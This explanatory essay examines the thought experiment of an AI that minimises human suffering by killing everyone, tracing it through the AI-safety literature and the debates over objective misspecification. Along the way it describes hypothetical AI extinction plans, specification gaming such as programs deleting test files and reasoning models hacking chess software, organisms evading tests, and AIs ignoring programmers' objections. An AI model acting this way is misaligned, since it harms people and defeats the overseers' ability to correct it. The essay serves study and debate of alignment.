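# The AI that ends human suffering by killing everyone: what the example shows

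## The example and where it comes from

The suffering-minimizer is a thought experiment in which someone builds a very powerful AI whose only final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake) is to minimize total human suffering. The AI works out that people will always suffer at least a little while they are alive, so it kills everyone. Writers on AI safety use the story to show how a machine could do exactly what its builders specified and still cause something none of them wanted. Moral philosophers have debated a similar story, with no machine in it, since 1958.

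An *objective* is the quantity that engineers build or train an AI system to maximize or minimize. Depending on the setting, they also call it a utility function or a reward function. A *specification* is the written or coded statement of an objective, as distinct from what its designers want. A *superintelligence* is a machine far more capable than any human at reaching its goals, whatever those goals are. *Perverse instantiation* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for satisfying a goal as stated in a way that defeats what its designers intended. In these terms, the suffering-minimizer is a superintelligence whose specification mentions only suffering. Its designers wanted people to have better lives, but the specification doesn't require keeping people alive.

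### The textbook passage

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave the AI version of the example in 2010, on page 1037 of the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) quotes most of the passage while arguing that international law obliges states to regulate AI.

Russell and Norvig are discussing how hard it is to pick the right utility function. They consider one that sounds humane, a function designed to minimize human suffering. They express it as an additive reward function over time, so the AI's score is the sum of the rewards at each moment. They then assume that people will "always find a way to suffer even in paradise", and conclude that the AI's best decision is to "terminate the human race as soon as possible".

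The argument needs the remark about paradise, even though it reads like a joke about human nature. If the AI could build a world in which people lived without suffering, it would gain nothing by killing them. It hurries because its function adds up suffering, so every further year with people in it increases the total. Russell and Norvig draw the practical lesson that we have to be very careful what we ask a machine for, whereas a human given the same instruction would easily see that nobody meant it literally. They blame the function and do not bring in any moral theory.

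### Muehlhauser and Helm's genie

Two years later, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) brought in moral theory. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, observe that whenever one philosopher defends a consistent set of moral principles, another shows that it leads to a conclusion most people find repugnant. They build on this by testing each theory the same way: they imagine something enforcing it everywhere and ask whether anyone would want the resulting universe.

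In their story, an unstoppably powerful "Golem Genie" appears and announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles covering every possible situation. It will then enforce those principles throughout the universe until the end of time, without exceptions or second thoughts. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory anyone tells it. The name comes from the golem of Jewish folklore, a creature that in some stories does exactly as told, with results its master did not foresee. Muehlhauser and Helm mention one that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

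Two properties make the genie dangerous. Muehlhauser and Helm call the first *superpower*. The genie can reshape reality so thoroughly that it will reach its goals by efficient methods no human would have expected. The second is *literalness*. The genie recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values, so it acts against what people would call common sense. Either property alone would be less worrying, since a literal-minded servant with ordinary powers does only small harm, such as ruining a dish, and one with vast powers and good sense might be very welcome.

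They then replace the genie with a machine. They call it a "machine superoptimizer" rather than a "superintelligence", because people who hear "intelligence" tend to expect other good qualities too, such as honesty or modesty. A superoptimizer is just very good at achieving its goals in a wide range of environments. One told to maximize pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each running a single blissful experience in a loop. One told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

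Between those two cases, Muehlhauser and Helm devote one sentence to negative utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would leave less total suffering. They expect that a machine whose only aim was to minimize human suffering would "find a way to painlessly kill all humans". They cite the textbook page and R. N. Smart's 1958 objection that negative utilitarianism would make it right to kill everyone painlessly.

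Putting those two citations together changed what the example was about. In the textbook, the problem starts with an engineer proposing a bad function, but in Muehlhauser and Helm's version a sincere negative utilitarian could code the theory correctly and get the same result. The word "painlessly" belongs to the philosophers' versions, though it also suits the machine, since a painful massacre would count against its objective.

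Muehlhauser and Helm also specify in a note that their superoptimizer has a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs. They contrast it with a reinforcement learning agent whose only goal is to maximize its reward. Such an agent might seize control of its own reward signal and stop pursuing outcomes in the world. The distinction matters for the example because an AI whose only goal was a low reading on a suffering gauge could tamper with the gauge and leave everybody alive.

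### The two books of 2014

Russell and Norvig published the example in 2010, four years before the two books that often get credit for it. Those books, Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014), published by MIRI, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), are both about what goals people should program into machines that surpass them.

In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used different examples in *AI risk*, a short summary of the case for concern. He imagines a spam filter that becomes intelligent and then powerful. Its task is to reduce the number of spam messages people receive, which it could do by having all spammers killed, shutting down the internet, or having everyone killed. A second AI has the task of raising human happiness as measured by surveys, and the most efficient method is to publicly execute anyone who reports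 being unhappy. Armstrong told a reporter a similar story that March. In The Next Web's *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014), an email anti-virus program finds that no more viruses will go out if everybody is dead and every computer is off. Armstrong called this "sort of a silly example" and said the point was how many different goals killing all humans would serve.

The reporter asked whether a rule against killing humans would help. Armstrong answered that an AI with such a rule might entomb everyone in concrete bunkers ten kilometres underground, on feeding drips, because anything else would leave them at greater risk.

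The suffering version appears under Armstrong's name in the press. HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans*, which retells an interview with The Telegraph, reports Armstrong's warning that a machine could take an instruction to "prevent human suffering" to mean "kill all humans". The article attributes this to nuances in human communication. In Armstrong's own summary, however, the AI may fully understand what people meant but have no motive to go along with it.

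Bostrom gave the example its technical name, perverse instantiation. In Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, it is one of what Bostrom calls malignant failure modes, failures that involve human extinction and so allow no second attempt. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, describes it as a case where the AI does what you ask, but the easiest way of satisfying the request is unforeseen and destructive. Its example is a request to make people smile, which the AI meets by manipulating their facial muscles or their neurochemistry.

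John Danaher follows the same example further in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The AI paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile. If the programmers see the danger and rule out direct interference with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them instead. If the goal is "make us happy", the AI implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Danaher argues that human beings have filters, some innate and some learned, that stop certain options from occurring to them. The programmers do not forbid the paralysis because they never think of it, but an AI without those filters has no reason to disregard it.

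People survive in all of these cases, whatever their condition. The suffering-minimizer fits Bostrom's definition just as well, but it is harsher than the smiles example and harder to fix by forbidding one method, because there are many ways to kill people.

### Relatives and forerunners

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has a variant in which an AI with the goal of making all people happy kills everybody, because "with zero people around all of them are happy". *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) quotes it next to Bostrom's examples. The variant depends on the logical rule that a statement about all people is true when there are no people, just as it is true that all the children of a childless couple play the piano. If the goal had been to maximize total happiness, an empty world would score zero and the AI would have a reason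 to keep people alive. The goal of minimizing suffering doesn't depend on this rule, since an empty world does contain less suffering than any world where someone suffers.

Yampolskiy's other example is an AI that makes all people happy by lobotomizing them. Aliman and Kester add two variants to show that replacing happiness with a better psychological concept does not solve the problem. An AI with the goal of making all people *flourish* could still kill everyone. It could also carry out a secret genocide, slow enough that the few people left in later generations know nothing about it and flourish.

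Stories about wishes granted too literally are much older than computers. The reading-group guide mentions genies and King Midas, and names Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" as an early case with artificial minds. The robots in that story exist to serve people and guard them from harm, and they end up forbidding almost everything a person might want to do, though they do not kill the people in their care. In 1984 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned more generally that the wider the choice of methods we leave to a servant, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. Muehlhauser and Helm quote that warning, but the oldest source they cite for the example of a machine that ends suffering by killing everyone is the textbook.

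### How it differs from the paperclip maximizer

The best-known thought experiment of this type is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. As Druzin and colleagues tell it, an advanced AI has the task of producing paperclips and sets about turning all the resources in the universe, including human beings, into paperclips or machines for making them. Everyone dies in this story too, but as a side effect. The AI's goal has nothing to do with whether people live, but they are made of usable matter and may get in the way. The suffering-minimizer, by contrast, achieves its goal by killing people, because the human suffering it is trying to reduce exists only where there are people.

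The paperclip maximizer would therefore have little reason to go after people who were out of reach, or if sparing them would barely reduce the number of paperclips it could make. The suffering-minimizer would have to go after them, since even one unhappy person on a distant planet adds to the suffering it is meant to minimize. Bostrom argues that an AI with the goal of making just a million paperclips would never be completely certain it had succeeded and would go on making more to be safe. By the same reasoning, a suffering-minimizer could go on searching for survivors indefinitely.

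The stories are also open to different objections. One reply to the paperclip story is that the builders were careless and should have given the machine a goal that included some concern for people. Danaher calls this the careful programming objection. The suffering-minimizer already has a goal of that kind, and its concern for people leads it to kill them. Armstrong's spam filter falls between the two. Its goal is as trivial as making paperclips, but killing everyone would directly accomplish it, because people send and receive the messages.

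Hardly anyone offers these stories as forecasts. Druzin and colleagues call the ones they retell "cartoon stories", exaggerated to make a point. There are three main views about what that point is. The first is that the written objective is at fault, because it left out nearly everything its writers cared about and a powerful machine acted on what remained. The second is that a capable AI would not act on the instruction this way, because anything clever enough to carry out the killing would also know that nobody had asked for it. The third is that the killing follows from the moral aim itself, so any person or machine that wanted only to minimize suffering would have to approve of it.

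## The view that the written objective is at fault

Most AI safety writers think the fault lies in what the AI's objective leaves out. The AI does not malfunction when it finds the action that scores best under that objective and carries it out. A weaker machine with the same objective might do a great deal of good by improving anaesthetics. The omission becomes lethal once a machine is powerful enough to use options its designers never considered.

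### The arithmetic

Suppose the AI has to minimize the suffering of everyone alive in each year, added up over all future years. A year's suffering can be zero but never less, so happiness cannot offset it. Each later year counts for less than the year before, by a discount factor g between 0 and 1. If S₀ is this year's total, S₁ next year's and so on, the AI minimizes

S₀ + gS₁ + g²S₂ + g³S₃ + …

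An empty world adds zero every year, and no world can score lower.

Suppose the population stays constant and the AI has two plans. In the first, it keeps people alive and builds the best world it can, but each person still suffers an amount r per year. Since 1 + g + g² + … equals 1/(1 − g), suffering under this plan totals r/(1 − g) per person. In the second, the AI kills everyone now, and each person suffers an amount k once and nothing afterwards. Killing everyone gives the lower total when k is less than r/(1 − g).

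Suppose 8 billion people each suffer 1 unit a year. The AI can either remove 99% of this suffering, so r = 0.01, or kill everyone, which causes 0.5 units per person, or 4 billion in total. With g = 0.99, the whole future counts as much as 100 years at full value, so the suffering left in the improved world adds up to 8 billion units, and the AI kills everyone. With g = 0.9, the future counts only as much as 10 years, so the total falls to 0.8 billion units, and the AI chooses the improved world. The choice switches at g = 0.98.

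These figures understate how well killing everyone would score. The AI would look for the gentlest method, and if it got k down to 0.05, killing would score better than improving the world even with g = 0.9. If the population grew by 1% a year, growth would almost cancel a discount factor of 0.99, and the improved world's discounted total would be 800 billion units instead of 8 billion.

### The premises

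This view blames the premise that nothing matters except reducing suffering. The written objective has no term for anything people lose by dying, so under it a century of good lives differs from a century of empty cities only in containing a small amount of suffering.

The AI must also give the future heavy weight, as the two discount factors show, and have the power to kill everyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour without malice. But they insist that the claim that it would cause extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many places and can adapt to severe disruption. In the example, a failed attempt would leave survivors in a ruined world, suffering far more than 0.01 units a year, so an AI that doubted it could succeed would have a reason to wait.

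The remaining premise is that the AI cannot bring suffering to zero while people are alive. To do that, it would have to end present suffering and be certain that suffering would never return. The premise sounds like the weakest of the four because a superintelligence might manage the first part. Suppose it has built a painless world but sees a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a collapse that would cause every person 10 units of suffering. Expected suffering is then 0.01 units per person per year, the same as in the worked example, and the AI kills everyone for the same reason. Extinction is the surest method, even where it isn't the only one, because suffering could hardly return to an empty world.

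Asking for less than perfection does not obviously help. In *Edge instantiation*, the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an agent that scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Even after filling the cauldron, the agent can raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling it in case something removes the water. Similarly, an AI told only to keep suffering below a low limit could raise its chance of success by killing everyone, because suffering is least likely to exceed the limit when nobody is alive.

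### Repairing the objective

Most people who hear the example want to rewrite the objective. One candidate is to minimize *average* suffering per living person, so that the AI gains nothing merely by reducing the number of people. If nobody is alive, the average is zero divided by zero, so the programmers have to choose a value for it. If they choose zero, the AI kills everyone as before. If they make extinction the worst possible score, the AI keeps a few people who hardly suffer and kills the rest. If the survivors suffer 0.0001 units a year, then with the earlier figures and g = 0.99, the discounted average is about 0.51, compared with 1 for keeping everybody alive. The secret genocide that Aliman and Kester describe, which leaves a few flourishing survivors, has the same structure.

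A ban on killing seems more direct. The AI could still stop people from having children. Suppose everyone now alive lives another 45 years in the improved world, and the AI can keep childlessness from adding to their suffering. The plans then compare as follows, in billions of units:

| Plan | g = 0.99 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the world as it is | 800 | 80 |
| Improve it and let births continue | 8 | 0.8 |
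| Kill everyone now | 4 | 4 |
| Improve it and end all births | 2.9 | 0.79 |

Ending births scores better than killing on these numbers, even without a ban on killing. It also scores better than the ordinary improved world at every discount factor, because the world is the same but has fewer people to suffer. Heavy discounting therefore protects the people now alive but not the species. If the programmers then require births, the AI can permanently sedate everyone, newborns included, much as Armstrong's AI puts people in concrete bunkers. In the original problem, sedation scores worse than death mainly because sedated people might wake.

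The programmers could instead give the AI a fixed penalty d for each death. The AI then chooses killing only when k + d is less than r/(1 − g), and in the worked example any penalty above 0.5 prevents it. But with g = 0.9999 the penalty would have to be almost 100, so the programmers would have to know quantities such as g in advance to set a safe penalty. Because everyone dies eventually, a penalty that covers natural deaths also gives the AI an extra reason to end births, since each birth leads to another penalty later. The AI would incur no penalty for ending births if only the deaths it causes counted.

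Subtracting happiness from suffering changes more. An empty world no longer has the best score, because a world of people who are happy on balance scores better. The AI would now try to produce as much happiness as possible from the available resources. It could do this by creating Muehlhauser and Helm's tiny digital minds or, if only humans count, by keeping as many blissfully drugged humans as it can feed. It might also kill the present population to make room for happier people, which is the replacement argument in moral philosophy. Few people would want any of these worlds, but if only human happiness counts, this repair does prevent human extinction.

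The AI could count frustrated wishes instead of pain. Killing people who want to live would frustrate that wish. If the frustration counts only once, it only makes k larger, and a long enough future of small disappointments still outweighs it. If it counts in every year after the death, killing adds a very large amount to the total. The AI then does better by removing the wishes, as Muehlhauser and Helm's superoptimizer does, or by ensuring that nobody new is born.

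Yudkowsky calls this pattern *edge instantiation*. For most objectives that people might write down, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an extreme of the possible outcomes, far from the ordinary case they had in mind. He credits Russell with the explanation that a machine maximizing some features of an outcome tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme. For example, an AI that maximizes the number of smiling faces will make each face as small as possible to fit more of them. Forbidding one extreme usually moves the optimum to the next. If the cauldron agent is told to move no more than 50 kilograms of material, it stays well within the limit by building a second agent that floods the workshop.

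### Does every repair fail?

Yudkowsky presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis. He expects simple patches for it to fail, but he does not call it unsolvable. Most of the support for it comes from cases like those above, and people who collect such cases choose the ones that go wrong.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, state the boldest version of this view. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that humanity would die out if a machine pursued almost any written goal as far as it could. The argument they examine begins with the difficulty of defining words like "human" and "alive" precisely enough for a machine. In this argument, a powerful agent with almost any mistaken goal would have reason to take apart the surroundings people depend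 on and use them as resources. Restrictions would fail because the agent could work through people, build copies of itself or dismantle whatever was restraining it.

Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the law is true. Instead, they list conditions that a mathematical model would have to meet before it could test the argument. A model in which the agent chooses between two buttons marked "help" and "harm", for instance, leaves out the difficulty of defining harm. They suspect that any model meeting all the conditions would be too complex to solve.

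*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about a simpler world, in which a person cares about several features that compete for limited resources and a robot's objective covers only some of them. Whenever the robot's optimization settles down, every feature left out of the objective ends at its minimum. The paper also proves when optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually leave the person arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, no gain in one feature that the available resources allow can make up for endless loss in another, and some omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. But the paper also shows that a person who revises the objective at intervals can come out ahead.

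Other proofs show that a wrong objective can be harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the gap between measure and goal as random and show that the result depends on how often the gap takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to gaps that depend on the goal. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the gap, raising the measure without limit also raises the goal without limit. When the two are independent and the goal has twice the variance, each extra point on the measure raises the goal by two thirds of a point on average. In another of their examples, where extreme gaps are much more common, raising the measure without limit drives the goal to its minimum. The suffering-minimizer's objective is one of the harmful ones because people want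 suffering cut from 1 unit to 0.01, but removing the last 0.01 means killing everyone.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reply that nobody can tell beforehand which case applies, because people cannot write their true goal in mathematical form and so cannot measure the gap between it and the written objective. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimize general-purpose AI. Their claim that harm is a plausible default is a judgement about complex goals, and the theorems do not establish it. They also stress that training never produces a system that exactly satisfies its written objective, because data, computing power and models are finite. This complicates the example, since a real AI trained to reduce suffering might pursue something else, which could be better or worse than the formula.

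### Small counterparts in real systems

Google DeepMind (2020) collected around 60 examples of AI systems that satisfied a specification without doing the intended task. A few older cases closely resemble the suffering-minimizer.

Russell and Norvig's textbook has a small example. An agent moves around a grid with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. *Grid-world ad Russell*, a Czech university course page, describes a set-up in which each move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. If each step carries a small penalty, the agent walks around to the good exit. If the penalty is harsh enough, it takes the nearest exit, even the bad one. The exits differ by 2 points, so ignoring slips, the bad exit is better whenever the extra steps to the good one would lose more than 2 points in total.

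Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a more general result about an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing more, and show that this is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. The agent therefore avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks death if they are all negative. Adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to what such an agent does, but here it can reverse the behaviour, because the reward for death stays at zero. The arithmetic is the same as the suffering-minimizer's, although this agent ends its own existence and not other people's. No computer could run this agent, and Martin and colleagues caution that real agents may behave differently.

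*How AI Agents Cheat*, a post on the blog kottke.org, lists a game-playing agent that killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. The entry is one line long, and its explanation is only one possibility. An agent might also kill itself at that point if replaying an easy level earned more points than attempting a hard one.

Evolved programs offer better-documented cases. In digital evolution, a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps those that score best and varies them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers in the field. In one, a system called GenProg was used to repair a faulty sorting program, and the test checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended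 on how closely a program's output matched some target files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score.

Maier and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment with much more capable systems. Researchers instructed reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win. This matches the example less closely than the deleted files do, because the models tampered with the game rather than removing what the score measured.

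The evolved programs also give mixed evidence about repairs. In the GenProg and target-file cases, better tests eventually produced programs that worked. Another researcher, Ofria, needed three attempts to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After the first, the organisms evolved to stop copying whenever they received the inputs used in the test. After Ofria randomized the inputs, they performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so many slipped through. A group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon, and the search put every atom at the same point. After they ruled that out, it found a solution that broke a different physical law, and they gave up. All of these researchers could look at a bad result and run the experiment again, which nobody could do after an extinction.

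### Russell's remedy

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) proposes replacing machines that have fixed objectives with machines that must serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. The formal version is an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The robot starts with a range of guesses and revises them as it observes what people choose, request and forbid.

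The uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 99% chance of benefiting people by 10 points and a 1% chance of harming them by 100. Acting at once is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 points on average. If the robot waits for permission, and people reject the plan only when it is bad, the average is 9.9. A robot with no doubts would gain nothing by asking. The robot must also be able to learn more. Russell notes that if it can never resolve its uncertainty, it can average its guesses into one definite objective and pursue that, which brings back the original problem. Killing everyone is a poor plan for a robot that is uncertain and can learn, since the plan might be a catastrophic mistake and no one would be left to correct it.

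One objection is that human choices are misleading evidence of what people value. People choose many things as a means to something else, and a machine that learns from their choices may mistake the means for the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly confusing the two can cause severe misalignment. In a small constructed example, a standard learning method blends what the person values for its own sake with what is merely useful, and a machine that optimizes the blend gets the person a true reward of −1. The proof concerns that method, and later systems might separate means from ends better, though perhaps not perfectly. A machine could make the same mistake about suffering. People go to great lengths to avoid pain, partly because it keeps them from working, sleeping or enjoying company. A machine that took avoiding pain to be their only goal would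 have learned the suffering-minimizer's objective by watching them, and it would keep asking permission only while it still gave some weight to other explanations.

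## The view that a capable AI would not act on the instruction this way

Russell's robot asks before it acts because its designers left it uncertain about its goal. Some critics of the suffering-minimizer example think a very intelligent machine would not need that design. They argue it would know that people who ask for less suffering do not want to die, so it would treat a plan to kill everyone as a sign that something had gone wrong.

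### The charge of contradiction

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made an early version of this objection in a dispute with Yudkowsky that began in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose measure of happiness was a neural network that recognized smiling human faces. Once powerful enough, the AI might cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, because the network would score them as highly as real faces. Hibbard replied that the story requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human being.

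Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes this exchange and builds a general argument from it. The nanny is an AI told to make people happy, and it does so by putting everyone on a dopamine drip against their will. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it proposes the same thing.

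The argument is that any intelligent system dealing with the real world would know that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, limited computing time forces it to cut searches short, and engineers may have introduced faults when they updated its reasoning. In the example, the programmers tell the machine that its plan conflicts violently with what they intended and that a design error is to blame. The machine would then carry out the plan only if it did not care about the error.

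Loosemore calls the assumption behind that answer the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". The doctrine is that once the machine reaches a conclusion, no evidence of faulty reasoning can make it reconsider. A machine that knew it was fallible could not consistently hold this doctrine, so Loosemore concludes that the stories describe an incoherent mind. He sees the same doctrine in the way Muehlhauser and Helm's genie takes instructions literally. He expects that a machine built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer.

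Loosemore blames the doctrine on a picture of AI as a logic engine, with symbols that have fixed meanings, explicit goal statements and a number to maximize. He prefers "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Such a system has no single line of code where one mistake could ruin its goal, and a plan to kill everyone would clash with much of what it had learned about people. He says there are no working general intelligences of the first type, and he counts the roughly seven billion human beings as examples of the second.

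This applies to the suffering-minimizer if the machine is supposed to doubt its estimates of total suffering. In the worked example with g = 0.99, killing everyone gives half as much total suffering as the improved world. Evidence that the AI had misjudged either total would be a reason to stop, and a machine that ignored such evidence would be a bad reasoner, as Loosemore says. But the programmers are protesting that they never wanted the AI to minimize suffering regardless of what else was lost, which is not evidence about either total. Even if the AI believes them completely, killing everyone still gives the lower total.

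### Knowing what people meant

Defenders of the example therefore reply that an AI can understand an intention without being motivated to follow it. Armstrong makes this point in *AI risk*, where the AI's goals are "the letter only". *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore's essay, makes the same point about Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky expects the AI to listen to its programmers' protests, understand them and correctly conclude that they now regard its goal as a mistake. The AI carries on because its goal does not include their opinion of it, not because it is too sure of itself to listen.

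People do something similar. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, quoted in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), points out that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction. People who learn where their desires came from keep them anyway, and do not suddenly find contraception abhorrent.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave this reply its slogan, that the genie knows but doesn't care. In the passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger considers whether the programmers could tell the young AI to drop its original values once it is intelligent enough to work out better ones. He answers that they would have to put that instruction into code too, and since the young AI would not already know what they mean by "better", they would have to write down criteria for it to aim at. If the criteria were slightly wrong, the AI would improve itself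 in a slightly wrong direction. Becoming more intelligent would not correct the error, because the AI would judge each improvement by the criteria it started with.

The same reasoning is a problem for Loosemore's prediction that a badly designed machine would repair itself. A suffering-minimizer could well replace a clumsy reasoning engine with a more flexible one. But it would choose the replacement it expected to lead to the least suffering, so the new engine would probably serve the old goal.

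The two sides make different assumptions about how the machine receives its instruction. In Russell and Norvig's version, the programmers write a function that takes a state of the world and returns a number. The machine has nothing to interpret, just as a thermostat doesn't interpret the number on its dial. Loosemore imagines a machine that receives words like "make people happy" and has to work out what they mean. That machine would be misreading the words if it arrived at the dopamine drip. The critics' charge therefore fails against the first version, where there is nothing to misread, but it is a serious objection to the second if the machine is already disposed to do what the words mean.

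Loosemore suggests supplying that disposition through a separate part of the program, the "checking code", which would compare the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a check of this type an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. In a longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he accuses Yudkowsky of assuming, without saying so, that efficiency outranks every other directive. He argues that engineers could rank efficiency much lower, and the scenario would then not arise.

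He has a point about the order of steps. A rule that the AI must get consent before any action is different from a goal of having as much consent as possible, and only the goal gives the AI a reason to perform brain surgery on people to make them consent. The rule is still hard to write, since someone has to define "action" and "free consent", and an AI looking for exceptions would find the weak places in those definitions. The proposal also gives up part of the original claim, because if the machine is safe only because engineers built in a check and ranked it above everything else, its intelligence alone did not make it safe.

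### Language models and the older warnings

Loosemore and his opponents wrote before anyone had a general-purpose AI to test. Large language models have changed the dispute because they fit neither picture well. They learn from enormous amounts of human text, and further training then rewards some kinds of response over others. The model receives an instruction as an English sentence, not as a formula for suffering that developers have attached to a planner, and its response depends on dispositions it already acquired in training.

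Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that this counts against the older warnings. A year later, he described what he took to be a common belief among AI safety theorists around 2015, that developers would give a general AI a specific goal, perhaps hard-coded in Python or C++, and the AI would pursue it rigidly to its logical extreme. In some illustrations, the goal was instead an English instruction, such as to make as many paperclips as possible, which the AI took far too literally. Barnett replied that language models usually do what their users mean. Because he considers these models general AIs, he thinks the worry about rigid literalness is misguided, at least for current models.

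His original argument was more technical. MIRI's researchers had described a problem of "value identification", which meant finding a function that could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones reliably enough for a machine to use. Barnett distinguished this from understanding human values, since an AI might understand them but keep quiet or lie about them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would judge whether an outcome was good or bad when asked, and its answers were close to those of an average person. Barnett concluded that developers would soon have an adequate substitute for the function that earlier writers had expected to be very hard to write. For the suffering-minimizer, this would mean replacing the formula with a question to a language model, which could immediately rate an empty world as bad. He accepted that getting a powerful AI to care about the answers was a separate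 problem and did not claim that GPT-4 had solved it.

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes them hard to get into an AI's preferences, and an AI that predicts them well may still not share them. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

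One commenter, responding to the proposal itself, pointed out that a programmer could also write a short program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. Nobody would think this solved much of the problem of making a superintelligence safe, so the commenter asked what a language model adds. Defenders of Barnett answered that a person on the telephone would be slower than the AI and would lack the context for its decisions, whereas developers could build the language model into the AI's own thinking. That seems right about speed and context, but it doesn't settle whether the AI would search for outcomes that the model wrongly approves. A model trained to judge outcomes may give its highest score to one that is as bad as an empty world and that nobody has thought to ask it about.

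Vojta Kovarik, who later co-wrote the paper on the extinction-level version of Goodhart's law, gave a more moderate reply. He granted that current language models care about people's preferences, but doubted that they would keep caring about them, and about nothing that conflicts with them, once developers made the models much more powerful and let them pursue goals for a long time. He said he would change his mind if there were a model that users could not trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs.

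Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, have moved further from the classic example than their critics sometimes suppose. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Soares says that most of the difficulty lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that choosing the target is a much smaller part. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a parable that Soares wrote in 2023. In it, a text-predicting AI becomes superintelligent, burns everyone for fuel and fills galaxies with strange puppet shows. Nobody asked for the puppet shows, which happen to satisfy some abstract drives that the AI picked up in training.

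If Soares is right, the suffering-minimizer is a misleading picture of the danger, because in the example builders can give a machine exactly the goal they chose, which he thinks nobody knows how to do. A real attempt would probably produce an AI that talked about reducing suffering while its training rewarded such talk, and later pursued something unrelated. People might die in both cases, but wording the objective more carefully would help only if the AI adopted it. Barnett's evidence is compatible with Soares's worry, since a model with quite different internal goals could still follow instructions well during training and ordinary use.

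That possibility makes the phrase "knows but doesn't care" harder to apply to a language model than to a genie. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post asked how anyone could tell that a language model only predicts what people want and doesn't also prefer it. A programmer can identify the goal in a hand-written formula by reading it, but researchers have to infer a language model's goal from its behaviour.

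### What current models do

On questionnaires, models behave much as Loosemore would predict. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and write alternative choices for each. People then marked the choices they would want the machine to make, and the researchers used the answers on which everyone agreed, which gave them a test of 264 answers to 51 questions. The model's judgements matched the human ones 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% when its prompt included a list of ethical rules. The machines' decisions in the original stories matched only 21.2% of the time.

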